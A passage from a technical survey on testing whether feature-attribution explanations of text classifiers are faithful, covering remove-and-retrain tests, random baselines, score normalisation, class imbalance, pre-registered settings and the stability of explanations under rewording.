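This is weaker evidence against the tests than it seems, because processing an explanation can make it more useful without adding information. For example, decrypting an encrypted copy of a perfect explanation would give a much better ranking of the features. Blurring may similarly make a noisy map more usable by averaging out the noise.

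Comparing two random removals is more convincing, because neither depends on the model. On photographs of birds, removing half of each picture as scattered pixels left a retrained network 70.99% accurate, while removing half as a single rectangle left it 28.15% accurate. Missing pixels are easy to infer from their neighbours when they are scattered, but not when they form a large block. An explainer that highlights compact regions therefore has an advantage.

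Song's team leave open whether the same happens in text. It is plausible, since a language model can often infer one missing word but not a missing clause. A tester can check by taking an explainer that highlights whole phrases and comparing the phrases it picks with random ones of the same lengths.

### Why the remedy for images does not work for text

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, point out that ROAD's fill relies on the properties of images, so the test applies only to vision. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, and the average of two colours is another colour, but there is no word halfway between "film" and "about". The nearest equivalent for text is to fill the gap with a word from a language model, which hides the gap but may restore the evidence the tester wanted to remove.

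Text can also leak the label without any visible gap. Madsen and colleagues describe a case where the word "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews. In a constructed version, it occurs in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones, and no other word is informative. A classifier that predicts "positive" when "and" appears and "negative" otherwise is 60% accurate.

An explainer that explains the correct label gives "and" a high score in positive reviews, where the word supports the label, and a low score in negative ones. The tester deletes the top-scored word from every review, which leaves "and" in 40 negative reviews and no positive ones. A new classifier can then label those 40 as negative and everything else as positive, which is correct for 140 of the 200 reviews, or 70%. Accuracy has risen even though the only informative word was deleted from the positive reviews.

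Madsen's team saw a slight rise of this kind with RoBERTa on one artificial task. They argue that leakage can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more. This holds for an explainer's own score when the test removes the highlighted words, but in a comparison, an explainer that leaks less can still rank above a more faithful one.

To check text for leaks, the tester can turn each edited text into a string of zeros and ones that marks the kept and removed positions, then train a small classifier to predict the label from the string alone. If the classifier does clearly better than always choosing the most common label, the positions leak information about the label. This check misses the "and" problem, but a rise in accuracy as more words are removed would be a warning sign.

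### Words that count against the label

The same problem affects any explainer that gives negative scores. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call it the sign issue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with strongly negative scores stay in the data, where a new model can learn from them. In the constructed example, these are the 40 cases of "and" in negative reviews.

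A feature with a negative attribution score is not always evidence against the label. The model's final step turns the labels' raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. A feature can therefore raise the correct label's raw score and still lower its probability, if it raises the other labels' raw scores more.

One fix is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. In the example, the tester would then delete "and" from both kinds of review, and accuracy would fall to 50%. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the highest-scored features and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy is better. They also replace full retraining with a short update of the original model. The version that needs the least computation, KAFT-C, updates only the final layer, using 10% of the training data, and is about 100 times faster than retraining from scratch.

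On three small image datasets with 90% of the features removed, ROAR ranked gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients all below random selection. The tests that kept the highest-scored features ranked integrated gradients first every time. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that their tests work, because integrated gradients has stronger theoretical support. But a test should help establish whether that theory holds for real models. The removed features were also set to the same reference value that integrated gradients uses, which gives that explainer an advantage.

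The result was not guaranteed, though, since on ImageNet integrated gradients did almost no better than random selection for one transformer. KAFT-C also stays closer to the original model than ROAR does, because it changes only the last layer. All the evidence comes from images.

### Explanations that encode the label

Tests that keep the highlighted features have the opposite weakness, because a leak improves the score. Suppose an explainer highlights a full stop whenever the classifier predicts "positive" and a comma whenever it predicts "negative". A model trained on these highlights would soon learn the code and predict perfectly.

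EVAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues, is supposed to catch such codes. It trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts with their true labels, then measures the evaluator's accuracy on the highlighted tokens alone. Because the evaluator wasn't trained on the code, a lone comma shouldn't help it predict the label. Hsia and colleagues counted an explanation as caught if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the classifier's, which was 92.5% on film reviews.

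They then wrote an explainer that uses nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. It counts how often each word occurs with each label in the training data and highlights the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted label.

| Tokens highlighted | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

EVAL-X catches the explanations with one or five tokens but passes those with ten or more. An explainer with direct access to the evaluator can pass with a single token, because it can search the review for one that makes the evaluator return the desired label.

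These highlights, like those from a sentiment dictionary, do not depend on how the classifier works, so a good EVAL-X score is not evidence of faithfulness. Hsia and colleagues note that EVAL-X's inventors were more concerned with justifying a label than with explaining a model.

### One model trained on random gaps

Training on random gaps is more useful when the test removes the highlighted words. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the original model on inputs with a random share of features missing, much as Hase's team did with incomplete texts. They then use this copy to test every explainer. Because the copy never trains on edits guided by an explanation, it cannot learn to predict the label from the positions of the gaps, or learn that a surviving "and" means "negative".

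The test also limits how much it removes, so that the edited inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning:

number of features removed = the smaller of α × s and β × n

Here s is the size of the rationale, n is the size of the whole input, α is the share of the rationale to remove, and β is the largest share of the input that was missing during fine-tuning. For a 100-token review with a 40-token rationale, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the limits are αs = 20 and βn = 10 tokens. The test therefore removes the smaller number, 10 tokens, chosen at random from the rationale, and averages the results over several draws.

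Zheng's team checked whether a test ranks explanations correctly by adding increasing amounts of noise to one explainer's scores, which gave them six versions in a known order of quality. On one set of image explanations, ROAR ranked the six almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of 0.99, where −1 means a perfect ranking. F-Fidelity reached −0.60 on the same set and −1.00 on several others.

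On text, the ordinary test without fine-tuning already ranked the versions almost perfectly for a recurrent network given film-review sentences and yes-or-no questions. F-Fidelity did no better. Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests when a model is robust to missing words, which they suggest checking by removing random tokens and measuring how much accuracy falls.

The result for text is reassuring, but the task was easy because it involved telling an explanation from a noisier copy of itself. Comparing LIME with integrated gradients is harder, since different explainers can leave behind different kinds of text. Also, not all text classifiers are robust to missing words, and accuracy fell sharply in Pham's experiments.

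### Choosing which model to test

| Test | Model that produces the score | Training on edits that follow the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, ROAD | The original | None |
| ROAR, Recursive ROAR | New models of the same type | Yes |
| KAFT-C | The original with an updated final layer | Yes |
| EVAL-X | A separate evaluator | None, only random gaps |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy of the original | None, only random gaps |

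If the tester can still change the classifier before deployment, the best choice is to train it on texts with parts masked at random, then test and deploy that same version. Madsen and colleagues introduced this masked fine-tuning in 2023. It did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on any of 16 datasets, and it allows the recursive test to run on one model without retraining.

If the classifier is already in use, a fine-tuned copy is the closest substitute. The tester should first check that the copy gives intact texts the same labels as the original does, then run the explainer on both models. If the two sets of highlights differ widely, a score from the copy is weak evidence about the classifier in use, even if the labels match.

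## Reading the score: random baselines, second operators and normalisation

A comprehensiveness score as high as 0.86 may only show that the model depends on most of its input. Removing a fifth of a text usually lowers the model's confidence, whichever fifth it is. To judge an explanation, the tester also needs the score for randomly chosen tokens and the best and worst possible scores for that model.

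Basu and Chakraborty found that the raw score and a comparison with random choices often lead to different verdicts. They removed steps from the written reasoning of ten language models on six tasks, and counted a raw score above 0.5 as a pass. They also measured how often the highlighted steps beat random ones, with a pass mark of 55%. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those the explanation passed only on the raw score. For one Llama model on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the highlighted steps beat just 20% of the random choices. Both pass marks are arbitrary, and changing them would change the count of 53, but a result of 20% would fail under any sensible pass mark.

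### Comparing a rationale with random tokens

Basu and Chakraborty's framework, ICE, makes the comparison separately for each text. The tester keeps the top 20% of tokens, deletes or replaces the rest, and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

score retention = (score with the rationale − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

A value of 1 means the rationale preserves the whole prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than with an empty input. The tester then repeats the calculation for 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that score lower than the rationale.

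Their example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive with a score of 0.78. With no text, the score is 0.50. The rationale is the words "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Deletion | Infill from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Score retention | (0.72 − 0.50) / 0.28 = 0.79 | (0.61 − 0.50) / 0.28 = 0.39 |
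| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

On ICE's scale, a win rate above 60% counts as faithful, 55 to 60% as weakly faithful, 50 to 55% as near-random and anything lower as anti-faithful. Basu and Chakraborty label the second result "weakly faithful", although its win rate of 68% is above their 60% threshold for "faithful".

A p-value estimates how often a random choice would do at least this well:

p = (1 + number of random sets that score at least as high) / (50 + 1)

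With deletion, the rationale beats 46 of the 50 random sets, so p = 5/51 = 0.098. With infill, it beats 34, so p = 17/51 = 0.33. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, and even a rationale that beat all 50 sets would only reach p = 1/51, or about 0.02. The average win rate over several hundred texts is much more informative than the result for any single text.

The limit on p-values matters when the tester counts how many individual explanations are significant. Basu and Chakraborty use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results below a chosen level, here 10%. For BERT they drew 100 random sets per text, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/101. If the correction covers 500 texts, no text can pass unless at least 50 have p-values that low, so the reported share of significant texts must be either zero or at least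 10%. It was zero in 17 of 20 combinations of explainer and dataset, but this could occur even if dozens of explanations beat every random set.

Short texts cause a different problem because a random set is more likely to be identical to the rationale. If a text has five tokens and the rationale is one of them, a fifth of the random sets will be that same token. ICE doesn't count ties as wins, so a randomly chosen rationale would have an average win rate of 40%, not 50%. A tester can avoid this by leaving out random sets identical to the rationale, or by counting ties as half a win.

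Subtracting the score for an empty input is an older idea. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) calls the gap between the full and the empty input the null difference, and points out that it depends on the class balance of the data and on how the model's probabilities are calibrated. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) gives this formula for normalised sufficiency, where S is one minus the drop in probability (with negative drops set to zero) and S₀ is its value for an empty input:

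normalised sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

For the example with deletion, S is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and S₀ is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, so the result is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. This equals ICE's score retention, and the two formulas always agree when no drop is negative. The older measure is still used, for example in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), which tests explanations of court-case classifiers. But it has no random baseline, so 0.79 could be good or bad depending on how much of the score random tokens retain. The win rate hardly needs the normalisation, because as long as the full text scores higher than the empty one, the formula rescales the rationale and the random sets in the same way without changing their order.

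### Explanations that do worse than random

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 500 texts from each of four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation type had an average win rate below 50%, 14 with gradient explanations and 4 with attention.

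Basu and Chakraborty describe anti-faithful explanations as actively misleading. That fits the worst case, gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, which had a win rate of 29.5%, but it fits many of the others less well. Nine of the 18 anti-faithful combinations had win rates between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals reported for other combinations extend about 2 to 5.5 points in each direction. If every explainer had chosen tokens at random, about 28 of the 56 combinations would have fallen below 50%. The count of 18 is therefore less informative than how far each win rate fell below 50%.

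Still, only the random baseline could reveal the bad cases. A raw sufficiency score for GPT-2's gradient explanations would not have shown that random tokens usually did better.

### When a second operator changes the verdict

ICE repeats the comparison with a second replacement operator. For attention explanations, changing the operator from deletion to infill moved the win rate across the 55% threshold in 5 of 28 combinations.

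| Model and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The largest change also reverses the ranking of two explainers. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention narrowly beats gradients under deletion, 86.4% to 83.7%. Under infill, attention falls to 42.6% while gradients barely change, at 83.4%.

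Most changes were far smaller. On the three tasks with short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points. Only four of the 28 gaps exceeded 10 points, and all four involved the two Llama models. So a second operator often gives results similar to the first, but a tester could not have known from the Llama results under deletion that they were unstable.

On short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of the combinations. On the long film reviews, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a severely damaged text, while infill preserves its length. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The two Llama models gained 20.5 and 22.8 points from infill, while the other five together lost slightly more than they gained. Testers shouldn't assume that one operator is always stricter.

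### What agreement between operators proves

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from both operators. They treat agreement as strong evidence, a gap as a measure of uncertainty, and the two results as bounds on the true value. But the true value may lie outside that range, because both operators can err in the same direction. If the operators measure slightly different things, there may also be no single true value to bound.

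They used six cases to check that agreement is trustworthy. Four were gradient explanations like the earlier one that picked the word "a" from a glowing review, and both operators gave them a win rate of 0%. All four come from one model, one explainer and one dataset, so they are nearly the same case. The other two, gradients for Llama-3.1 on e-SNLI and attention for Qwen on long reviews, were explanations they call genuinely faithful. But these had the two highest win rates of all 56 combinations under deletion, and the paper gives no other evidence that they were faithful. Selecting explanations for their high scores and then finding that they score highly is partly circular. A better check would use models whose true explanations are known in advance.

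The choice of operator still matters with a random baseline. In a small test with GPT-2 on 100 film-review sentences, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but only about 13% with two kinds of mask. The random sets went through the same masks, so if the baseline cancelled the damage, the win rates would have been similar. Basu and Chakraborty leave masks out for this type of model because masks produce degenerate outputs. That is reasonable, but whether "both operators agree" then depends on which operators the tester includes.

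### Why AOPC scores from different models are not comparable

Comparing an explanation with randomly chosen tokens shows whether it does better than chance, but not how close it comes to the best possible explanation. The best possible AOPC also differs from model to model, which Edin and colleagues demonstrate with four toy models. Each has four features, a to d, and returns 1.0 when all are present.

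| Model | Output | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.7 if a or b is present, plus 0.3 if c or d is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.7 if a and b are both present, plus 0.3 if c and d both are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

A perfect explanation of model 1 removes d, b, a and c in that order. The output drops by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. A perfect explanation of model 2 starts with c, and the drops of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 average 0.90. The second explanation scores higher because model 2 depends mostly on one feature, not because the explanation is more accurate.

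Models 3 and 4 differ only in how their features combine. In model 3, either of two features is enough, so removing only one has no effect. In model 4, removing one feature of a pair removes the contribution of both. As a result, the worst possible ordering for model 4 (0.65) scores higher than the best possible ordering for model 3 (0.60).

The remedy is to express each score as a position between the model's own limits:

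normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

(The published equation has a misprint: it subtracts the highest value in the numerator. The accompanying algorithm is correct.) Suppose an explainer removes the features of model 1 in the order b, d, a, c, with drops of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and those of model 2 in the order b, c, d, a, with drops of 0.1, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. Both explanations have an AOPC of 0.725, but the normalised scores are 0.225/0.25 = 0.90 for model 1 and 0.375/0.55 = 0.68 for model 2. The first explanation only swapped two features of similar weight, while the second put a minor feature ahead of the most important one.

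The highest possible AOPC also differs between real models. On the same set of short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare AOPC across models, including Hase and colleagues' work on incomplete texts.

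Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, and a text of 12 tokens has 479 million. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. Keeping five orders was enough on four of their five datasets, but the news-topic classifiers needed 1,000. At five, the search on BERT took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512.

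Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalisation. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of explainers, comprehensiveness | Ranking of explainers, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
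| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rankings of models changed a great deal in some columns and very little in others, while rankings of explainers on a single model mostly stayed the same. Someone choosing between LIME and integrated gradients for one classifier can therefore usually skip the compute-heavy search, but claiming that one classifier's explanations are more faithful than another's requires it.

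Normalisation does not fix the edits. The upper limit comes from a search for the order of masking that lowers the output fastest, and that order may exploit the model's odd reactions to masks. A low normalised score can then mean that the explainer failed to predict these reactions, rather than that it misdescribed how the model handles ordinary text. On long Yelp reviews, the best explainer's normalised score was still 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates the explainers' assumptions, such as that features are independent, but strange inputs could also produce the difference.

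### When one class produces most of the score

The label can affect the score as much as the model does. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect toxic Wikipedia comments and have nearly equal F1 scores (90.3 and 90.7). Crothers and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one at a time until the prediction changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens masked, so it is higher when the prediction changes sooner. BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa scored 11.8.

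RoBERTa's prediction never changed for 86% of the comments, however many tokens were masked. It was arguably right to keep its answer, because about 91% of the comments in the dataset were not toxic, and masking words in a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. BERT's prediction stayed the same for only 9% of the comments. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the dataset, BERT must have called many harmless comments toxic once enough tokens were masked, and this worse behaviour gave it the better score. Crothers and colleagues recommend against using such scores to compare models.

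The same asymmetry affects sufficiency. For Wikipedia comments without personal attacks, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* found that even empty rationales had high sufficiency. After normalisation, the human rationales for that class were barely more informative than no text.

The most systematic evidence comes from time series, such as sensor readings, rather than text. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested five explainers on four datasets with two kinds of neural network and six operators. They calculated their score much like Blücher's symmetric relevance gain, and a higher score is better.

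On a dataset called FordB, scores for one class clustered around zero with every operator, while those for the other class varied widely and were often high. Baer and colleagues propose an adjusted score that penalises such differences. For two classes it is

adjusted score = average score − ½ × (difference between the two class averages)

where the difference is always positive. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 0. When both classes have the same number of examples, as in these experiments, the formula simply returns the score of the worse class. On FordA, a similar dataset, an explainer that removes features had an average of 0.205 when the test replaced values with zero, and an adjusted score of −0.001. One class therefore scored about 0.41 and the other nothing. The operators with the best averages often had the largest differences between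 classes.

Baer and colleagues attribute the effect to classifiers that associate the replacement value with one class, as with missingness bias. Another possible cause is that a class like "not toxic" is the model's default answer when it finds no evidence of anything else. No word would then support that answer strongly, so there would be little for an explanation to find or for a test to remove. The adjusted score is low whether the operator is at fault or the test is working properly but has little to measure.

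It is therefore better to report each class separately. Suppose an explainer's comprehensiveness is 0.40 for toxic comments and 0.02 for harmless ones. The average is 0.21 on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 0.058 on one where 10% are toxic. Although the explainer and the model are the same, a reader who sees only the averages would think the explainer had failed on the second set. A random baseline for each class would also show whether 0.02 is low because the explanation is poor or because no choice of tokens moves the output.

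### Keeping the same amount of text

ICE gives every random set the same number of tokens as the rationale, but soft sufficiency lets explainers with high average scores keep more text. Huang and Chan measured how large this imbalance can be before they correct for it, using a Llama model on long film reviews.

| Explainer | Words kept, on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
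| Grad-ELLM (their own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores ranked second of the eight methods in this comparison because they kept ten times as many words as value zeroing, a method that measures the effect of blanking out each token inside the model. When every method kept the same expected share of words, random scores ranked last on these reviews for both language models that Huang and Chan tested.

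Equalising the text doesn't guarantee that the test can detect a good explanation. On short film reviews, Huang and Chan's corrected version of comprehensiveness ranked random scores above all eight explainers for one language model and above seven of the eight for the other. The equalised scores alone cannot show whether the explainers or the measure failed on these reviews. For soft sufficiency on the same kind of text, most explainers beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context or whether the explainers put the top words in the wrong order.

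### Choosing the settings before seeing the results

Every control in this section adds a choice, such as which operators to use, how many tokens to keep or how to treat each class. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the scores can often determine which explainer scores best. Wickstrøm and colleagues did this deliberately with image classifiers and three explainers (LRP, plain gradients and KernelSHAP). They allowed three sizes for the region removed at each step, three operators, and the option of normalising the attribution scores. These options are all common in published work and give 18 combinations. The table shows the results they could get on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of medical images.

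| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | **43.5** | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| Gradients | 25.9 | **19.6** | 20.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.4 | 20.0 | **19.6** |

Lower scores are better, so each explainer wins with the settings chosen for it. This is unsurprising, because if three explainers were equally good and the 18 combinations gave independent results, each explainer would have a more than 99.9% chance, 1 − (2/3)¹⁸, of coming first at least once. Real settings give related results, which lowers that probability, and on ImageNet the team found no settings that moved gradients out of first place.

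The results of the text experiments with ICE also depend on the experimenter's choices. For GPT-2 on German reviews, gradients beat attention by 7 points when the rationale was 10% of the tokens, but attention beat gradients by almost 25 points when it was 50%. On English film reviews, attention led by 10.7 points with the standard prompt and trailed by 11.8 with a shorter one. GPT-2 is a weak classifier with these prompts, so better models may be less sensitive to such choices. Still, someone who tried several prompts and reported only one could conclude that either method is better.

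Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks, which leaves much less room for manipulation. The results can contradict those from the usual practice. Gradients scored best on three of the four datasets with the settings that they took as standard, but had the worst average rank over all settings on all four. However, the method takes a lot of computation, and it gives an unsuitable operator the same weight as a good one. An evaluator could also still manipulate the results by choosing which settings to include. The average ranks varied a good deal from setting to setting, which a single number per explainer would not show.

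An easier safeguard is for the tester to write down the settings along with the claim before the test. The tester should specify a second operator, the number of random sets per text, the exact prompt if the classifier is a language model, and the conclusion to draw if the operators disagree. If the classifier has several labels, the tester should also commit to reporting results for each.

Some settings need trial runs, because nobody can know beforehand which operator suits a particular model. The tester can do these runs on separate texts and without any explanations, by removing random tokens and checking for lost accuracy and missingness bias. Because the runs don't involve explainers, the tester can't use them to pick settings that favour a particular one.

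## Testing whether an explanation survives rewording

The tests in the earlier sections edit the tokens that an explanation highlights and check whether the output changes. In a stability test, the tester instead rewords the text without changing its meaning or the model's prediction, runs the explainer again, and checks whether the attribution stays the same.

Some papers use "stability" for something else. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls an attribution stable if adding a few features to the rationale rarely changes the prediction, a property closer to sufficiency. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the similarity of SHAP scores over pairs of texts with the same label. A low average isn't necessarily a fault, because one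 positive review can praise the acting and another the script.

### Measuring the change

Suppose a tester rewords "The acting is simply superb" as "The acting is truly excellent", and the classifier labels both "positive".

| Original token | Score | Rank | Reworded token | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.60 | 1 | excellent | 0.40 | 1 |
| simply | 0.15 | 2 | truly | 0.10 | 3 |
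| acting | 0.10 | 3 | acting | 0.30 | 2 |
| is | 0.03 | 4 | is | 0.05 | 4 |
| The | 0.02 | 5 | The | 0.02 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the differences between the ranks, which are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.90

The Jaccard index divides the number of tokens that two sets share by the number of distinct tokens across both. The top two tokens are "superb" and "simply" in one text and "excellent" and "acting" in the other. If the tester counts "superb" and "excellent" as the same token, the sets share one of three tokens and the index is 0.33, but it falls to 0 if the tester compares spellings.

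Rank-biased overlap compares the top token of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, giving each comparison less weight than the one before. In one common setting, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so swapping only the first two tokens lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.5.

Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, show how much the choice of similarity measure and threshold matters. They searched for rewordings of twenty short symptom descriptions that would push the similarity between the LIME explanations of the original and reworded texts below a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, one of their search methods succeeded for 30% of the texts using a weighted Jaccard index and for all of them using Kendall's rank distance. Using the plain Jaccard index, the same method succeeded for 5% of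 the texts at a threshold of 30% and for all of them at 60%.

### Rewordings that change the attribution

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) introduced TextExplanationFooler in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*. The program searches for near-synonym replacements that change the attribution most while keeping the predicted label fixed. They tested it on five datasets and six kinds of model, with gradients, integrated gradients and attention as explainers, and replaced up to 40% of the words. In every case, the correlation between the old and new attribution scores fell further than with random synonyms. For one news item it fell to −0.07, although the model was still 97% confident in the label "World". They concluded that the explanations lack faithfulness.

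But many of these edits are poor rewordings. The program replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton" in that news item, and its most frequent replacements included "cinematographic" for "movie", "tar" for "oil" and "wicked" for "bad". Rewordings found for one model and explainer also changed the explanations from others, in some cases lowering the correlation by about 0.4 more than random synonyms did. This could happen if the edits changed the texts in ways that all the models reacted to.

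Largely the same team then took the size of the edit into account. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, define

instability = the largest value, over rewordings, of (change in attribution / change in text)

The ratio is the change in attribution divided by the change in text. The change in attribution is (1 − correlation) / 2, and the change in text is measured with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Rewording "press the delete key" as "hit the delete key" gave a correlation of −0.05, so the attribution changed by 0.525. The text changed by a little under 0.02, so the ratio was 30. TextExplanationFooler produced "newspaper the delete key", with a correlation of 0.6 and a ratio of only 1.1.

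The new search uses a language model to propose words that fit the context. For most of the 16 combinations of model and explainer on each dataset, it found instability 30 to 50% higher than TextExplanationFooler did. But instability is the attribution change divided by the text change, so it is very sensitive when the text barely changes. With an attribution change of 0.525, reducing the text change from 0.02 to 0.015 raises the ratio from 26 to 35.

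A replacement word can fit the context and still change the meaning. The search turned "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" into "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers", and the encoder's similarity score for the two articles was 0.97. The label was "Sports" and the edit added two sports words, so a faithful explanation should change.

*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) compares four kinds of edit on 872 film-review sentences, using integrated gradients to explain a RoBERTa classifier. An edit counted as successful if the label stayed the same but the attribution scores changed strongly. Misspellings succeeded for 86% of the sentences, synonyms for 67%, changes of word ending for 40% and deletions for 32%. The misspellings altered the highest-scored word, such as "astounding" to "astoumding". People can still read the misspelled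 word, but the classifier may not process it as the same word, and may then rely on the rest of the sentence.

### LIME's sampling noise

LIME fits its scores to copies of a text with words removed at random, so two runs on the same text can give different explanations. Burger, Chen and Le measured this noise in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) before testing any rewordings. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top, averaged over three classifiers.

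| Texts | Average length | Top words compared | Same text, LIME repeated | Random rewording | Searched rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 tokens | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 tokens | 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Gender-bias dataset | 11 tokens | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

On film reviews, rewordings found by search displaced 27% of the top words, but rerunning the explanation on unchanged text displaced 17%. Random rewordings displaced only two percentage points more than rerunning did. The order of the top five words also varied between runs on the same review, with an average rank correlation of about 0.55, counting negative values as zero.

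Random rewording had a much larger effect on the shortest texts, probably because the experiment allowed at least three replacements, which is over a quarter of an 11-token text. The random edits may also have replaced some of the top-ranked words.

Using more damaged copies reduces the noise in LIME's explanations. On film reviews, explanations based on fewer than 4,000 copies changed considerably when the number of copies changed slightly. Burger and colleagues argue that an earlier study overestimated LIME's instability because it used only 500 copies. Getting two different explanations of the same review is a real problem for a user, but using more copies may solve it. The difference between the explanations is not evidence that LIME is sensitive to wording.

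LIME's handling of repeated words can also be mistaken for instability. In a social media post that contained both "think" and "thinking", the search replaced "think" with a second "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, so the new score covered two words instead of one and would be expected to rise.

### Typical and worst-case rewordings

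A search reports the most damaging rewording it can find, so its results are weak evidence of how an explanation responds to ordinary rewordings. Suppose each replacement has a 5% chance of changing the top word, independently of the others. A search that tries 150 replacements then has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one that changes it, though most users would never encounter that replacement.

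Atmakuri and colleagues found that deleting the lowest-scored word changed the explanation substantially in 7% of sentences, compared with 32% when a search chose the deletions. The search also deleted more words, three on average, so the choice of words accounts for only part of the gap.

A search that runs LIME on each candidate rewording and keeps the one with the least similar explanation is also biased towards candidates whose run happened to be noisy. The tester should therefore rerun LIME several times on the chosen rewording and use only the new runs.

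Worst cases matter if someone has a reason to manipulate explanations, such as a company that wants to hide why its model refuses applicants. A tester then needs to search for worst-case rewordings and check that they keep the original meaning.

### Has the model's reasoning changed?

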